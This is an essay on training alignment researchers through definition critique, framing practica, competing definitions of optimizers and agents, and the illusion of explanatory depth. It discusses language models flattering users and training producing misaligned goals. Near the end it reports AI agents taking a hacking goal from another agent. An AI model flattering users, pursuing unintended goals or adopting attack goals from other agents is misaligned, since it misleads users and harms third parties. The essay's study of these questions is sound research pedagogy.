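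Arnold also wanted people to get better at predicting how their own plans will turn out. The introduction to his essay series gives this as an example of feedback that is vaguer than a physics puzzle's but closer to what people care about. A mentee might write, "70% that I'll still be using this definition in four weeks." After fifty predictions, they can see whether the ones they gave 70% came true about 70% of the time. This might help them decide when to give up, since someone who keeps abandoning definitions they were 90% sure of has reason to put less work into the next one.

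However, like the physician with the unwashed hands, mentees can make these predictions come true themselves, in their case by clinging to a bad definition. It is better to predict something that somebody else decides, such as whether a colleague given an hour to break the definition will succeed.

### Language models as critics

A language model can criticise a mentee's definition within seconds, as often as the mentee likes, but the criticism may be too unreliable to solve the problem of scarce feedback. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but neither they nor mentors can check a definition of agency that way. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a mentee who asks whether a definition is good may be told that it is even when it isn't.

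A mentee can test whether a model is telling them what they want to hear by submitting the same definition in two separate conversations, once as their own and once as a rival's that they want to refute. If the model praises it the first time and tears it apart the second, neither verdict is much evidence of the definition's quality.

Asking the model to be harsh doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of a mentee's definitions are bad, and a harsh model objects to 80% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. When it objects, the probability that the definition is bad rises only from 50% to 57%. A mentor can estimate these rates for a model by giving it some definitions with known flaws and some that have survived a lot of criticism, preferably all unpublished so that the model can't have read about them.

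It seems safer to ask a model for counterexamples than for a grade, because the mentee can check a counterexample without trusting its source. For example, the mentee can check whether a definition exempts a chess program that exploits a bug, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model's output is flattering. The mentee should look for counterexamples before asking the model, though, to get practice finding them.

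## Practising by generating examples

The framing practicum, which John Wentworth invented and published as a series on LessWrong, is an exercise short enough for those weekly slots. Each practicum briefly explains one abstract pattern, usually from mathematics. The learner then comes up with three examples that don't resemble any they have seen before. In a bonus step, they ask the questions that the pattern suggests about each example. The exercise should take 15 to 30 minutes and requires no knowledge of alignment.

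In *Framing Practicum*, the introduction to the series, Wentworth says much of the value he gets from mathematics comes from tools that suggest which questions to ask, which approximations to make and what to ignore. He compares using such a tool to following a rule like "when I notice this, I do that". He thinks the hard part is noticing that a tool applies, and that useful questions come fairly easily afterwards. Learners practise noticing by searching for examples, then practise asking questions in the bonus step. The examples have to be new so that learners come to recognise the pattern itself rather than familiar cases.

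Wentworth reports no test of this. It does fit the restaurant experiment, in which students knew about chance but rarely thought to mention it.

### A practicum on bistability

*Framing Practicum: Bistability* begins with a marble in a bowl that has two dips and a hump between them. Wherever the marble starts, it ends up at the bottom of one of the dips. It rolls back after a small push, but a big enough push sends it over the hump into the other dip, where it stays. A system is bistable if it has two states, each of which it returns to after small disturbances.

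Wentworth's favourite examples come from electronics. A signal buffer makes low voltages lower and high voltages higher, turning 1 volt into 0.01 volts, for example, and 4 volts into 4.99. Without buffers, a 5-volt signal would fall to 4 volts and then 3 as it passed through a circuit, until nobody could tell whether it was meant to be high or low.

Learners should think of bistability when something that can vary continuously keeps ending up in one of two distinct states, or when something stores information for a long time. (A marble in an ordinary bowl always ends up in the same place, so its position can't record anything.) They can then ask:

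- How big a push would switch the system to its other state?
- What would make the hump higher or lower?
- If the system has just switched, which pushes were too small to have caused it?
- How often will random disturbances switch it by accident?

For example, a higher hump makes a computer's memory more reliable, but it also makes the memory harder to write to.

A mentor can give a mentee this description, set a timer and ask for three examples. Wentworth tells participants that their examples needn't be good, useful or even correct, as long as they are new to them. He wants commenters to build on each other's ideas rather than tear them apart, and says he may remove unkind comments even if they are valuable. A mentor could similarly protect the mentee from early criticism by saying nothing until all three examples are on paper. After that, the mentor should probably be more critical than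 Wentworth's rules encourage, because a mentee who never hears which examples fit the description may keep making the same mistake.

### What a mentor could say about the answers

Readers posted their answers below the exercise. A mentor can check most of them by asking what would happen after a small push in each state.

One of the best answers is about the broken windows theory, which holds that crime breeds more crime. The reader reasoned that, if the theory is right, most neighbourhoods should have either low or high crime, with few in between. They then asked whether to look for this pattern in cities, neighbourhoods, blocks or buildings, and whether failing to find it among cities should count against the theory. A mentor would have little to correct, since the reader has turned a loose theory into a question that crime figures could answer. The mentor might ask the reader to predict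 which scale will show the pattern before anybody looks at the figures.

Another reader suggested that people who get to know a sect may have any sort of relationship with it at first, but end up either in or out. Getting in is fairly easy, but getting out is very hard. The example fits well, and a mentor could ask what would lower the hump for somebody who wants to leave. A commenter had thought about apps in a similar way: a tedious sign-up keeps people out, and having to move their content elsewhere keeps them in.

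In the chess example, a player can move a piece through the air in endless ways, but it ends up on a definite square. This alone could just mean that players ignore small differences in where a piece stands. A commenter completed the example by adding that when they put a piece down across the edge of a square, they want to push it fully inside. A mentor could lead the mentee to this point by asking what corrects a badly placed piece.

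"It's snowing or it isn't" is a borderline example. A commenter found it plausible but didn't know what would drive the weather into one of two states. Having a word for snowing doesn't mean that the states between snow and no snow are unstable. A mentor should ask for a mechanism and, if the mentee can't think of one, leave the example as an open question.

A third reader claimed that people forget some facts unless they review them, but that a fact eventually sticks for good. Someone doubted that there was any hump, because software that schedules reviews keeps lengthening the intervals, even to decades. The same person then suggested a better version, in which people can review and keep a fact they still recall, but can't get it back once they lose it completely. Mentors should hope for this sort of repair when they question a borderline example.

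The answer about throwing something upwards fails. The reader says the object's speed has two equilibria, because the object either falls back and stops or reaches escape velocity and leaves forever. But a small push would leave the escaping object slightly faster or slower for good. The reader has confused two possible outcomes with two states that a system returns to. A mentor should say so plainly, or the mentee will start to see bistability wherever there are two possible outcomes.

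Another reader proposed Schrödinger's cat, which lives or dies depending on whether an atom decays, but then called it a bad example because the cat is already in one equilibrium and needs a kick to reach the other. The marble is usually in one of its dips too, so the mentor should correct this reason for rejecting the example. The cat fits because a living cat recovers from small disturbances and a dead one stays dead. The atom is just one possible kick, and the big axe the reader also suggested is another. A commenter's objection about quantum mechanics doesn't affect whether the cat fits.

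### Examples that fit too easily

Wentworth also wrote a practicum on timescale separation. If something changes much more slowly than whatever one cares about, one can treat it as constant. For example, a swimmer passing a piece of iron on the seabed can ignore that it is rusting. If something settles much faster, one can treat it as already settled. Participants had to apply this to examples from earlier practica.

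One reader did so, then added examples that the idea didn't fit. It did fit strong dislike of a food, which changes over years and so is constant when choosing dinner. But the reader thought timescales added nothing to the chess example, because a move results in a definite position only if one ignores small differences in space. Jazz improvisation didn't fit either, because what stays the same is an abstract quality that itself involves movement.

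The exercise didn't ask for such cases, but a mentor could require two, with reasons, for every three examples. Without them, a mentee can complete the exercise by describing almost anything in the pattern's vocabulary. The chess example would also be good to argue about, since one reader thought players ignore small differences in position and another wanted to correct them.

Readers can even find examples of a pattern that hardly exists. In 2021, a reader called DirectedEvolution contributed *Framing Practicum: Semistable Equilibrium*, about resting points that attract a system from one side and repel it on the other. Its main illustration was a film scene in which two drivers race towards a cliff. They have a reason to stop before the edge, but a car that goes over speeds up as it falls. The first person to answer suggested meteors, nuclear arsenals and an evening spent looking through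 video games, then admitted that meteors weren't a true example and that nuclear arsenals might not be either.

Wentworth objected that a semistable point in the exact mathematical sense should basically never occur. Suppose x changes at a rate of x². Zero is then semistable, because x rises towards zero and slows down if it starts below zero, but rises away from zero if it starts above. If the rate is x² + 0.01, x never comes to rest. If the rate is x² − 0.01, there are two resting points, a stable one at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. Adding or subtracting even a tiny constant therefore removes the semistable point. DirectedEvolution replied that a slow system with rare disturbances could still spend a long time near such a point.

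Despite this objection, Wentworth gave DirectedEvolution $40, because he had never thought about anything quite like the frame and liked the examples. He would have paid $10 more for a better name and a formal definition that fitted the examples more cleanly. This is a reasonable way to reward new ideas, but would be a bad way to judge a mentee's grasp of a concept. The readers had probably been looking for the vaguer idea of a point of no return, and the mismatch became obvious only when somebody compared the examples with the definition. Similarly, a mentee who can give three examples of an "agent" may be using three different concepts.

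Learners can also repeat what they already know. Several answers about bistability were versions of being alive or dead, and one reader admitted that all three of their examples were similar because each described a person moving between two ways of life. A reader of the practicum on stable equilibrium had to avoid physics and markets to feel that they were finding examples rather than remembering them. To prevent this, a mentor can rule out fields where the mentee already knows the pattern.

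*Using e-assessment for interactive example-generation tasks* (Kinnear and Kontorovich, 2024) reports a pilot of two ways to get varied examples from students, with seven linear algebra students taking part. Three had to give three examples that were as different as possible. The other four used a computer system that assessed their examples and prompted them for another with different properties. A mentor can prompt a mentee in the same way in conversation. For instance, if the mentee describes a habit, the mentor can ask for an example that doesn't involve people.

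### Whether inventing examples beats reading them

Researchers in mathematics education have studied similar exercises more carefully. Anne Watson and John Mason have long argued that students should construct their own examples of a concept. They recommend asking for several examples of the same type, or for one that has a certain property but lacks another, so that students see what can vary. *The power of student-generated examples in mathematics* describes a lesson in which students gave numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. They first offered small numbers such as 8 and 15, and for the next task stranger ones such as 700,001 and 1. They then discussed what to do about negative numbers.

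People often cite a 1997 study by Dahlberg and Housman in support of such exercises. They gave eleven mathematics undergraduates an unfamiliar definition and a few minutes to study it. Four students made up examples without being told to, and Dahlberg and Housman reported that these students learned more and were better at judging conjectures. But these four may have been stronger students to begin with, and even they had mixed success in understanding the concept. In 2003, Housman and Porter used the same materials with twelve students. Three made up examples spontaneously, and none of those three succeeded on the proofs that followed.

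Iannone, Inglis and colleagues (2011), in *Does generating examples aid proof production?*, ran a randomised experiment with 53 mathematics students from four universities in Britain and the United States. They all learned that a function is "fine" if it equals zero at every whole number. For twenty minutes, 25 students worked on twelve tasks while the other 28 read worked answers to them. One task was to find a fine function that isn't continuous, such as the function that equals 0 at whole numbers and x everywhere else. Everyone then had twenty minutes to prove four statements, including that the sum of two fine functions is fine.

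The students who had invented examples did slightly worse than those who had read them, by 0.13 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 in favour of reading to 0.42 in favour of inventing, so inventing could still have a moderate benefit. Both groups worked with examples, so the experiment can't show whether examples help, only that inventing them had no clear advantage over reading them. It also tested proofs, whereas Wentworth wants people to recognise a pattern in an unfamiliar situation.

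Iannone and colleagues suspected that students don't invent examples the way mathematicians do. They watched nine students work with another new concept, in which a function is "preserved" on a set if it sends every member of the set to a member of the same set. The students made 62 attempts to generate examples and succeeded in 30. In 51 attempts, they recalled a familiar function and hoped it would fit, sometimes without checking. In the other 11, they modified a function that already had some of the required properties. Nobody used a third strategy, which is to work out what else must be true of the example until it's clear how to build it.

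One student who needed a function defined for every number wrote 1/x, which has no value at 0, and said "it feels all right to me". The researchers may have missed a mistake too. They count it as a success that another student shifted the parabola x² to (x + ½)² to get a function that has a minimum and is preserved on the numbers from −1 to 0. As printed, the function's values on those numbers are between 0 and ¼, so it isn't preserved, although subtracting ½ would fix it. A mentor should therefore demonstrate how to modify and check an example, instead of only asking for more examples.

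Inventing examples seems to work better than only rereading a definition. In three experiments with 487 undergraduates, psychologists taught eight concepts such as the just-world hypothesis, the belief that people get what they deserve. Some students repeatedly made up examples and restudied the definitions, while others only restudied. Two days later, the first group was moderately better at producing examples and recalling definitions. In the first experiment, students who made up better examples in practice did much better when tested on producing them later (a correlation of 0.75). But when the psychologists got students to produce better practice examples, the students didn't learn more, so the correlation may only reflect that some students were already good at producing examples.

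Sorting other people's examples may be just as useful as inventing your own. In an experiment with 83 student teachers, those who classified examples learned concepts better than those who read or invented them, with no difference between reading and inventing. But *Comparing example generation with classification in the learning of new mathematics concepts* (Kinnear, 2022) found little difference between inventing and classifying examples in an online university course. A mentor could therefore follow each practicum with a sorting task. The readers' answers about bistability would suit this because they include cases that fit, cases that don't and cases people disagree about.

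### Asking for a different definition

In a practicum, learners start from a pattern and look for cases. In some of the tasks in Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises*, they instead start from a published measure or test and propose another. For example, Ngo asks readers to evaluate a measure of how far a neural network divides into separate modules, and to suggest alternatives. He also asks them for the limitations of a measure called "effective data transferred" and for other ways to measure the same thing.

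Ngo's list of exercises ranges from standard facts about machine learning to open research questions, and assumes roughly the knowledge gained in an introductory technical course on alignment. Even a one-star task can take a while because it may require reading a paper first. Ngo also tells readers to keep asking whether each exercise is useful.

Ngo's ideal exercise is hard to leave alone, "can be stated clearly", and seems well defined but turns out to have interesting depths. When a commenter proposed investigating the neurons of some new kind of network, Ngo liked the idea but thought it too broad, because people wouldn't know where to start or how much progress they were making. vEnhance similarly wants exercises to be concrete and enjoyable, but warns teachers not to make them too tricky, because people find even obvious things hard when they first learn a subject. vEnhance also prefers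 exercises that help students understand something to ones that check whether they understand it. A mentor might save Ngo's open-ended tasks for mentees who can already find flaws in a simple definition.

One commenter particularly liked the requests for alternatives. They thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might have done harm by introducing distinctions, such as the one between speed, collective and quality superintelligence, that they later found hard to set aside. Having to produce a second definition could help, because it reminds people that somebody chose the first one.

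Ngo's two-star task about planning shows how this might work. Some researchers had tested for planning by giving a network more time before it acts and checking whether it performs better. Ngo asks for another test. A mentee might propose training a network to reach a goal in a maze, then blocking its usual route and seeing whether it immediately takes the best detour. The mentor can then ask for a case in which the two tests give different results. A network that had practised on thousands of blocked mazes might have memorised what to do at each kind of blockage. It would pass the detour test, but extra time might not help it. The mentee then has to decide whether to call this planning, and what they wanted to know when they asked whether a network plans.

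## Practising on thermostats, bottle caps and evolution

"Optimizer" is a good word for a longer exercise of this kind, which can take an afternoon. Researchers have published many definitions of it and of related words such as "agent", and these definitions classify some ordinary things differently. The mentee first writes a definition and decides whether it covers a thermostat, a bottle cap and evolution. The mentor then introduces the published definitions one at a time, and the mentee predicts whether each covers the same examples before working it out. There is no evidence yet that such a session improves anyone's thinking, but most of the answers take only a few minutes to check.

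### What each case is for

A thermostat steers the temperature of a room, yet few people would say it wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can predict some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that he considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that supports this treatment. "It heats when the room is below 20 degrees" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. By contrast, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because one still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give the path directly. Researchers can use the thermostat to test whether a definition requires more than steering.

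A bottle cap causes an outcome without aiming at it, so it can be used to test whether a definition of optimisation distinguishes the two. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), and Filan credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan worried that programmers might unknowingly train a controller that does optimisation of its own. He wanted a definition that people could check by reading the code before running the system.

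Evolution has no mind, but it produced wings, eyes, and minds with aims of their own. Mentees who think that optimizers need intentions have to explain what evolution is doing instead, while those who accept it as an optimizer have to keep its "aim" separate from the aims of the animals it produced.

### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a ranking of outcomes by preference. One finds the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and calculates

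optimization power in bits = −log₂(share).

An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, one in the best quarter scores 2, and one in the best millionth scores about 20. These fractions depend on how probable each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing.

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a thermostat, a room is equally likely to be in any of 20 temperature bands, and the thermostat keeps it in the best 2. That is 1/10 of the bands, so the thermostat scores about 3.3 bits. Without a cap, a bottle's water is equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 arrangements, only one of which has all the water inside the bottle. A cap that keeps all the water in scores about 10 bits.

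Before concluding that the cap is three times as much of an optimizer, the mentee would do better to ask where the 20 and the 1,000 came from. If the thermostat holds the temperature for three hours, and each hour's temperature would otherwise have been independent of the last, the share is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 and the thermostat scores the same as the cap. If the bottle stands on a quiet shelf, where the water would have stayed inside nine times out of ten anyway, the cap scores 0.15 bits. These assumptions change the scores without any change to the objects. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the number seems to reflect the size of the problem space more than anything else, and that is certainly true of the ranking here.

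The 10 bits are still informative. Yudkowsky says highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process that produced them, and in this case there was one, the person who designed the cap. But another commenter added that if we knew any optimizer around would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimizer.

Yudkowsky adds that we should describe something as an optimizer only if no simpler description works, so a mentee who rejects his account because of the bottle cap is being too hasty. If a coin always comes up heads, we needn't say that it wants to. The cap can be described simply as a rigid object of a certain shape, so it isn't an optimizer either, and Filan concedes that it isn't a very compelling counterexample to the full account. But he is uncomfortable with this condition, because a program would stop being an optimizer for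 anyone who understood it well enough to predict each of its steps, even though it would still do everything that made it worrying.

Filan's better counterexample is his liver. It is hard to describe mechanically, and his bank balance would be much lower if it stopped working, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance. So improving an outcome, compared with what would happen if the system weren't there, isn't enough to make the system an optimizer for that outcome. Filan later argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that it isn't necessary either. For example, if a second thermostat takes over whenever the first one fails, removing the first would make no difference to the room's temperature, but while the first is working it steers the temperature as much as any other thermostat.

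### Watching the system recover, or looking inside it

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) analyses the whole system instead of trying to identify which part is the optimizer. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when disturbed. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess will still reach the right answer if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. Bouncing billiard balls also come to rest, but they don't qualify because moving one of them changes where they end up.

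A thermostat together with its heater and room qualifies as an optimizing system. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature falls and then comes back. The bottle doesn't qualify because its cap keeps water inside but doesn't return water that is already outside. In Flint's terms, the target set is no smaller than the basin. He thinks asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

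A ball in a valley, like the marble from the practicum on bistability, also counts as an optimizing system. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot trying to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the valley with the robot is more robust than the valley alone. Flint also asks how separable the optimizer is from what it optimizes, and whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot can make it move the ball to the top of the hill instead, and turning a dial changes a thermostat's target, but no tiny change will make a ball without a robot roll to a different place.

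*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an optimizer by its internal process. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, although a designer optimized it by searching for a shape that would hold water. A thermostat compares one reading with one setting, which is hardly a search.

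A mentor can challenge this definition with AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that it plays Go at a high level even without the tree search it normally runs with. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. If the network merely reacts to positions, it isn't an optimizer under the search definition, but an opponent would be wise to treat it as one. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about.

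Evolution is also an awkward case for the definition. The paper uses it as an example of an optimizer, and it does try out variants and keep some of them, but it is hard to say where evolution explicitly represents its objective. Nothing in nature contains a formula for fitness the way a training program contains a formula for the score. A mentee who notices this problem unprompted has understood the definition.

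### Testing for agents and goals

The remaining definitions concern agents and goals, and each comes with a test that one can carry out, at least in simple cases.

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They assign probabilities to many possible devices, which map inputs to outputs, and to many possible agents, which act to reach a goal. They start with even odds between the two kinds of explanation and update on the behaviour they observe. For example, if the observed behaviour had a probability of 4 in 1,000 under the agent explanations taken together and 1 in 1,000 under the device explanations, the probability that the system is an agent would be 4/5. They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with coloured balloons as possible goals.

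In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock the right size to block a pipe might pass as an agent trying to stop the water. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy grid can go left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenters lower the 0.9 to 0.1, going right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The rock doesn't count as an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

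If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so on its own the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished system no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A mentee could test the claim about finished systems on a language model, whose weights don't change while people use it, by telling it that two buttons have swapped functions and seeing whether it presses the other one.

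In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is, rather than classing it as goal-directed or not. The score measures how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does scores 0.69 (ln 2), the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A system that can't affect the goal scores zero.

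The thermostat's choice has the same structure as the mouse's. If the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm and the thermostat always responds correctly, it also scores 0.69. A thermostat wired backwards gets the same score because it is just as predictable, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems negative scores. The cap scores 0 if it has only one option, but if a mentee describes it as "choosing" between holding and leaking, it scores 0.69 because it always holds. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables one picks, and should count only as the evidence those variables provide.

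The table compares the definitions. An asterisk marks a verdict that came from the people who proposed the definition. The others are inferences, and a mentee might reasonably dispute some of them.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bottle cap | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: bits alone | 3.3 bits in the invented case | 10 bits in the invented case | Many bits, if one ranks outcomes by fitness |
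| Yudkowsky: bits, and no simpler description | Borderline | No | Probably yes |
| Flint: returns to a small target set | Yes, with heater and room | No* | Yes, if one can name a stable target |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | No | No* | Yes*, though its objective is hard to locate |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device | On the borderline* | Probably a device | Unclear what its inputs and outputs are |
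| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt | No alone, yes with its designers* | No alone, yes with its designers | Yes, over generations |
| MacDermott and colleagues: predictable from a goal | 0.69, the maximum for one on/off choice | 0 or 0.69, depending on the options | Depends on what counts as a choice |

### What to listen for

Many of the disagreements in the table arise because people draw the system's boundary in different places. "The thermostat" can mean the box on the wall, the box with its heater and room, or the box with the engineers who designed it. When a mentee changes their verdict, the mentor should ask whether they are still judging the same system. The mentor should also check whether the mentee is confusing "optimized" with "optimizing", which is why people misjudge the bottle cap.

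Another bad sign is a definition that gains a clause for every case. One commenter on Filan's post suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible behaviours that affect it, and connect its sensing to its behaviour in a way that tends to increase some objective. This handles the early cases well, since the cap senses nothing and the liver senses blood rather than bank balances. But the commenter wasn't sure about bubbles, which move towards lower pressure in boiling water and count only if one says they have the "option" of moving elsewhere. Evolution doesn't obviously sense anything. If the mentee replies that it senses things "in a way", the mentor can ask what kind of process wouldn't sense things in that way.

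It also helps to change one feature of a case. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. On an ordinary day it does the same thing as an ordinary cap. The mentee can go through the table and say which verdicts change, and what one would have to do to the caps to tell them apart.

### Selecting for small groups of insects

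In Richard Ngo's insect exercise, mentees predict what happens when researchers select for groups with few members. Mentees who already know that flour beetles ended up eating more eggs and young can still try to explain why the beetles did this instead of breeding less, which would also have produced small groups.

A beetle that holds back from breeding leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours, so restraint becomes rarer within each group even while the researchers favour small groups. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and makes the group smaller, so cannibalism does well under selection both within and between groups. Measuring selection in bits doesn't distinguish the two behaviours. If researchers bred each generation from the smallest of eight groups (an invented number), they would apply 3 bits of selection per generation whether the groups shrank through restraint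 or cannibalism.

After the prediction, *Alignment research exercises* asks whether a particular bias influenced the reader's expectations. A mentor can make this more concrete by asking whether the mentee predicted restraint because it would be good for the group or because they had worked out which beetles would leave more offspring.

### From evolution to misaligned AI, and Pope's objection

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain how training could produce a system with the wrong goal. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

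1. Evolution selects organisms by how well they pass on their genes.
2. In humans, this produced brains that look for ways to reach goals.
3. Those goals aren't to pass on genes, so people may decide not to have children.
4. Training selects neural networks by their score, so it too might produce a network that pursues something other than the score, and the difference might appear only in new circumstances.

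They illustrate the last step with a system that is trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward until someone puts the system in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

Quintin Pope, whom Filan interviewed on his podcast AXRP (2023), thinks people can learn more about AI from how humans form values during their lives than from evolution. He can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Evolution selected genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and reward signals, and each brain then learned its values from its own experience. The genome doesn't record what was learned, and selection acts only once a generation, whereas a brain changes all the time. Training a neural network, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will act. So Pope thinks training should be compared to a person's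 learning during life. People like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them. This suggests that trainers should be careful about what they reward, but it gives no special reason to expect a network to acquire some unrelated goal.

One reply is that the argument depends less on evolution than Pope supposes. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. However much evolution differs from training, it still shows that selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another.

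Another reply is that Pope's comparison is sound but less reassuring than he thinks. If parents praise a child for good marks, she may come to care about learning, marks or praise, and nobody may be able to tell which for years. This is the same problem as with the red doors, and it arises here without any reference to genomes.

Someone could also reply that AI systems are becoming more like Pope's picture of evolution and the brain. A model that reasons for hours about a hard problem does a lot of thinking that its trainers never adjusted step by step. But unlike evolution, trainers can read that reasoning and change the model in response.

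Pope's objection seems strong against anyone who uses evolution to estimate the probability of misaligned goals, because the two processes differ in ways that could easily change the estimate. It is much weaker against the claim that such goals are possible. A mentor can ask the mentee which numbered step Pope rejects. If the mentee says that evolution isn't really an optimizer, they have returned to the earlier puzzle and missed his point.

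### When the puzzle becomes wordplay

Recent papers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat pursuing a temperature at the low end, then a chess engine, then a human being. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for agency that the thermostat fails, because it only compares the temperature with its setting and doesn't assess whether anything matters. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues and classes the thermostat as reactive, with no model of its own of its actions' effects.

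Some researchers doubt that better definitions will bring agreement. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and offer several counterexamples to the work of MacDermott and colleagues. In one, a mouse beside a black hole falls in whichever way it walks, so nobody can tell whether it is trying to reach the black hole or just wandering. This seems a minor problem, since one can say that the mouse's choices make no difference.

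Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry? Does a thermostat aim at 20 degrees in the room or 20 degrees at its own sensor? If somebody holds a candle under the sensor, the two temperatures differ, and the heater stays off while the room gets cold. The question is useful even if the thermostat has no goals, since it leads to an experiment whose result an engineer needs when choosing where to put the sensor.

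If two mentees agree about the candle, the open window and the reversed heater but still argue about whether the thermostat "really" has a goal, they are arguing about a word, and the mentor can stop them. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) allows that there may be no single correct notion of agency and that different fields may need different ones. Someone predicting a system can use Dennett's stance, while someone deciding whether a network is safe in new circumstances will care more about whether it searches or adapts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines agents by their competence, meaning how close they come to the best possible success rate on goals up to a certain complexity, and so avoids the question of what a system wants.

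The same test works on current AI systems. According to *Math for AI safety*, in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which they got from another AI agent. A mentee could spend a week on whether they were agents in the full sense without helping anyone prevent the next attack. It would be more useful to ask how a goal passes from one system to another, and which tests in the table would have detected the goal before the agents acted.

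## Checking whether understanding is only felt

After an afternoon discussing examples like thermostats and bottle caps, a mentee will probably use the word "optimizer" more fluently, and may mistake this fluency for understanding. The mentor may make the same mistake, because a mentee who has only picked up the vocabulary can say the same sentences as one who understands the definition. People make a similar mistake about everyday objects. They tend to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

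*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about short-range radio. Similarly, a mentee may know when alignment researchers use the word "optimizer" without knowing what makes something an optimizer.

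Hearing that other people understand something can also make us feel that we understand it. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of some scientific information 3.11 on average if they had heard that scientists understood it, and 2.70 if they had heard that scientists didn't. But learning that someone else understands a thing doesn't teach us how it works. A mentee who joins a group in which everyone seems to know what "agency" means could easily assume that they know too.

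### Zippers and bicycles

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these.
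4. They answered a question that requires understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings for devices fell. Ratings for facts, such as capital cities, and for film plots fell much less, and ratings for procedures, such as baking a cake, didn't fall. Keil (2003) concludes that people judge these other kinds of knowledge fairly accurately. Mills and Keil (2004) found the illusion about devices in second-grade children too. Warning people about the test made the drop smaller but didn't remove it, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

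Later experiments suggest that the drop can be small, and that explaining accounts for only part of it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments with 831 people. Participants rated how well they understood six things, tried to explain one of them, and rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about 0.10 standard deviations, which in the second experiment was half the drop among people who had tried to explain something.

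Explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. For instance, people who had tried to explain a speedometer became less sure that they knew how snow forms. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found that ratings fell even more for devices people hadn't explained than for those they had, and that part of the drop lasted a week. Wilson also mentions regression to the mean as a possible explanation for some of the drop, since unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones.

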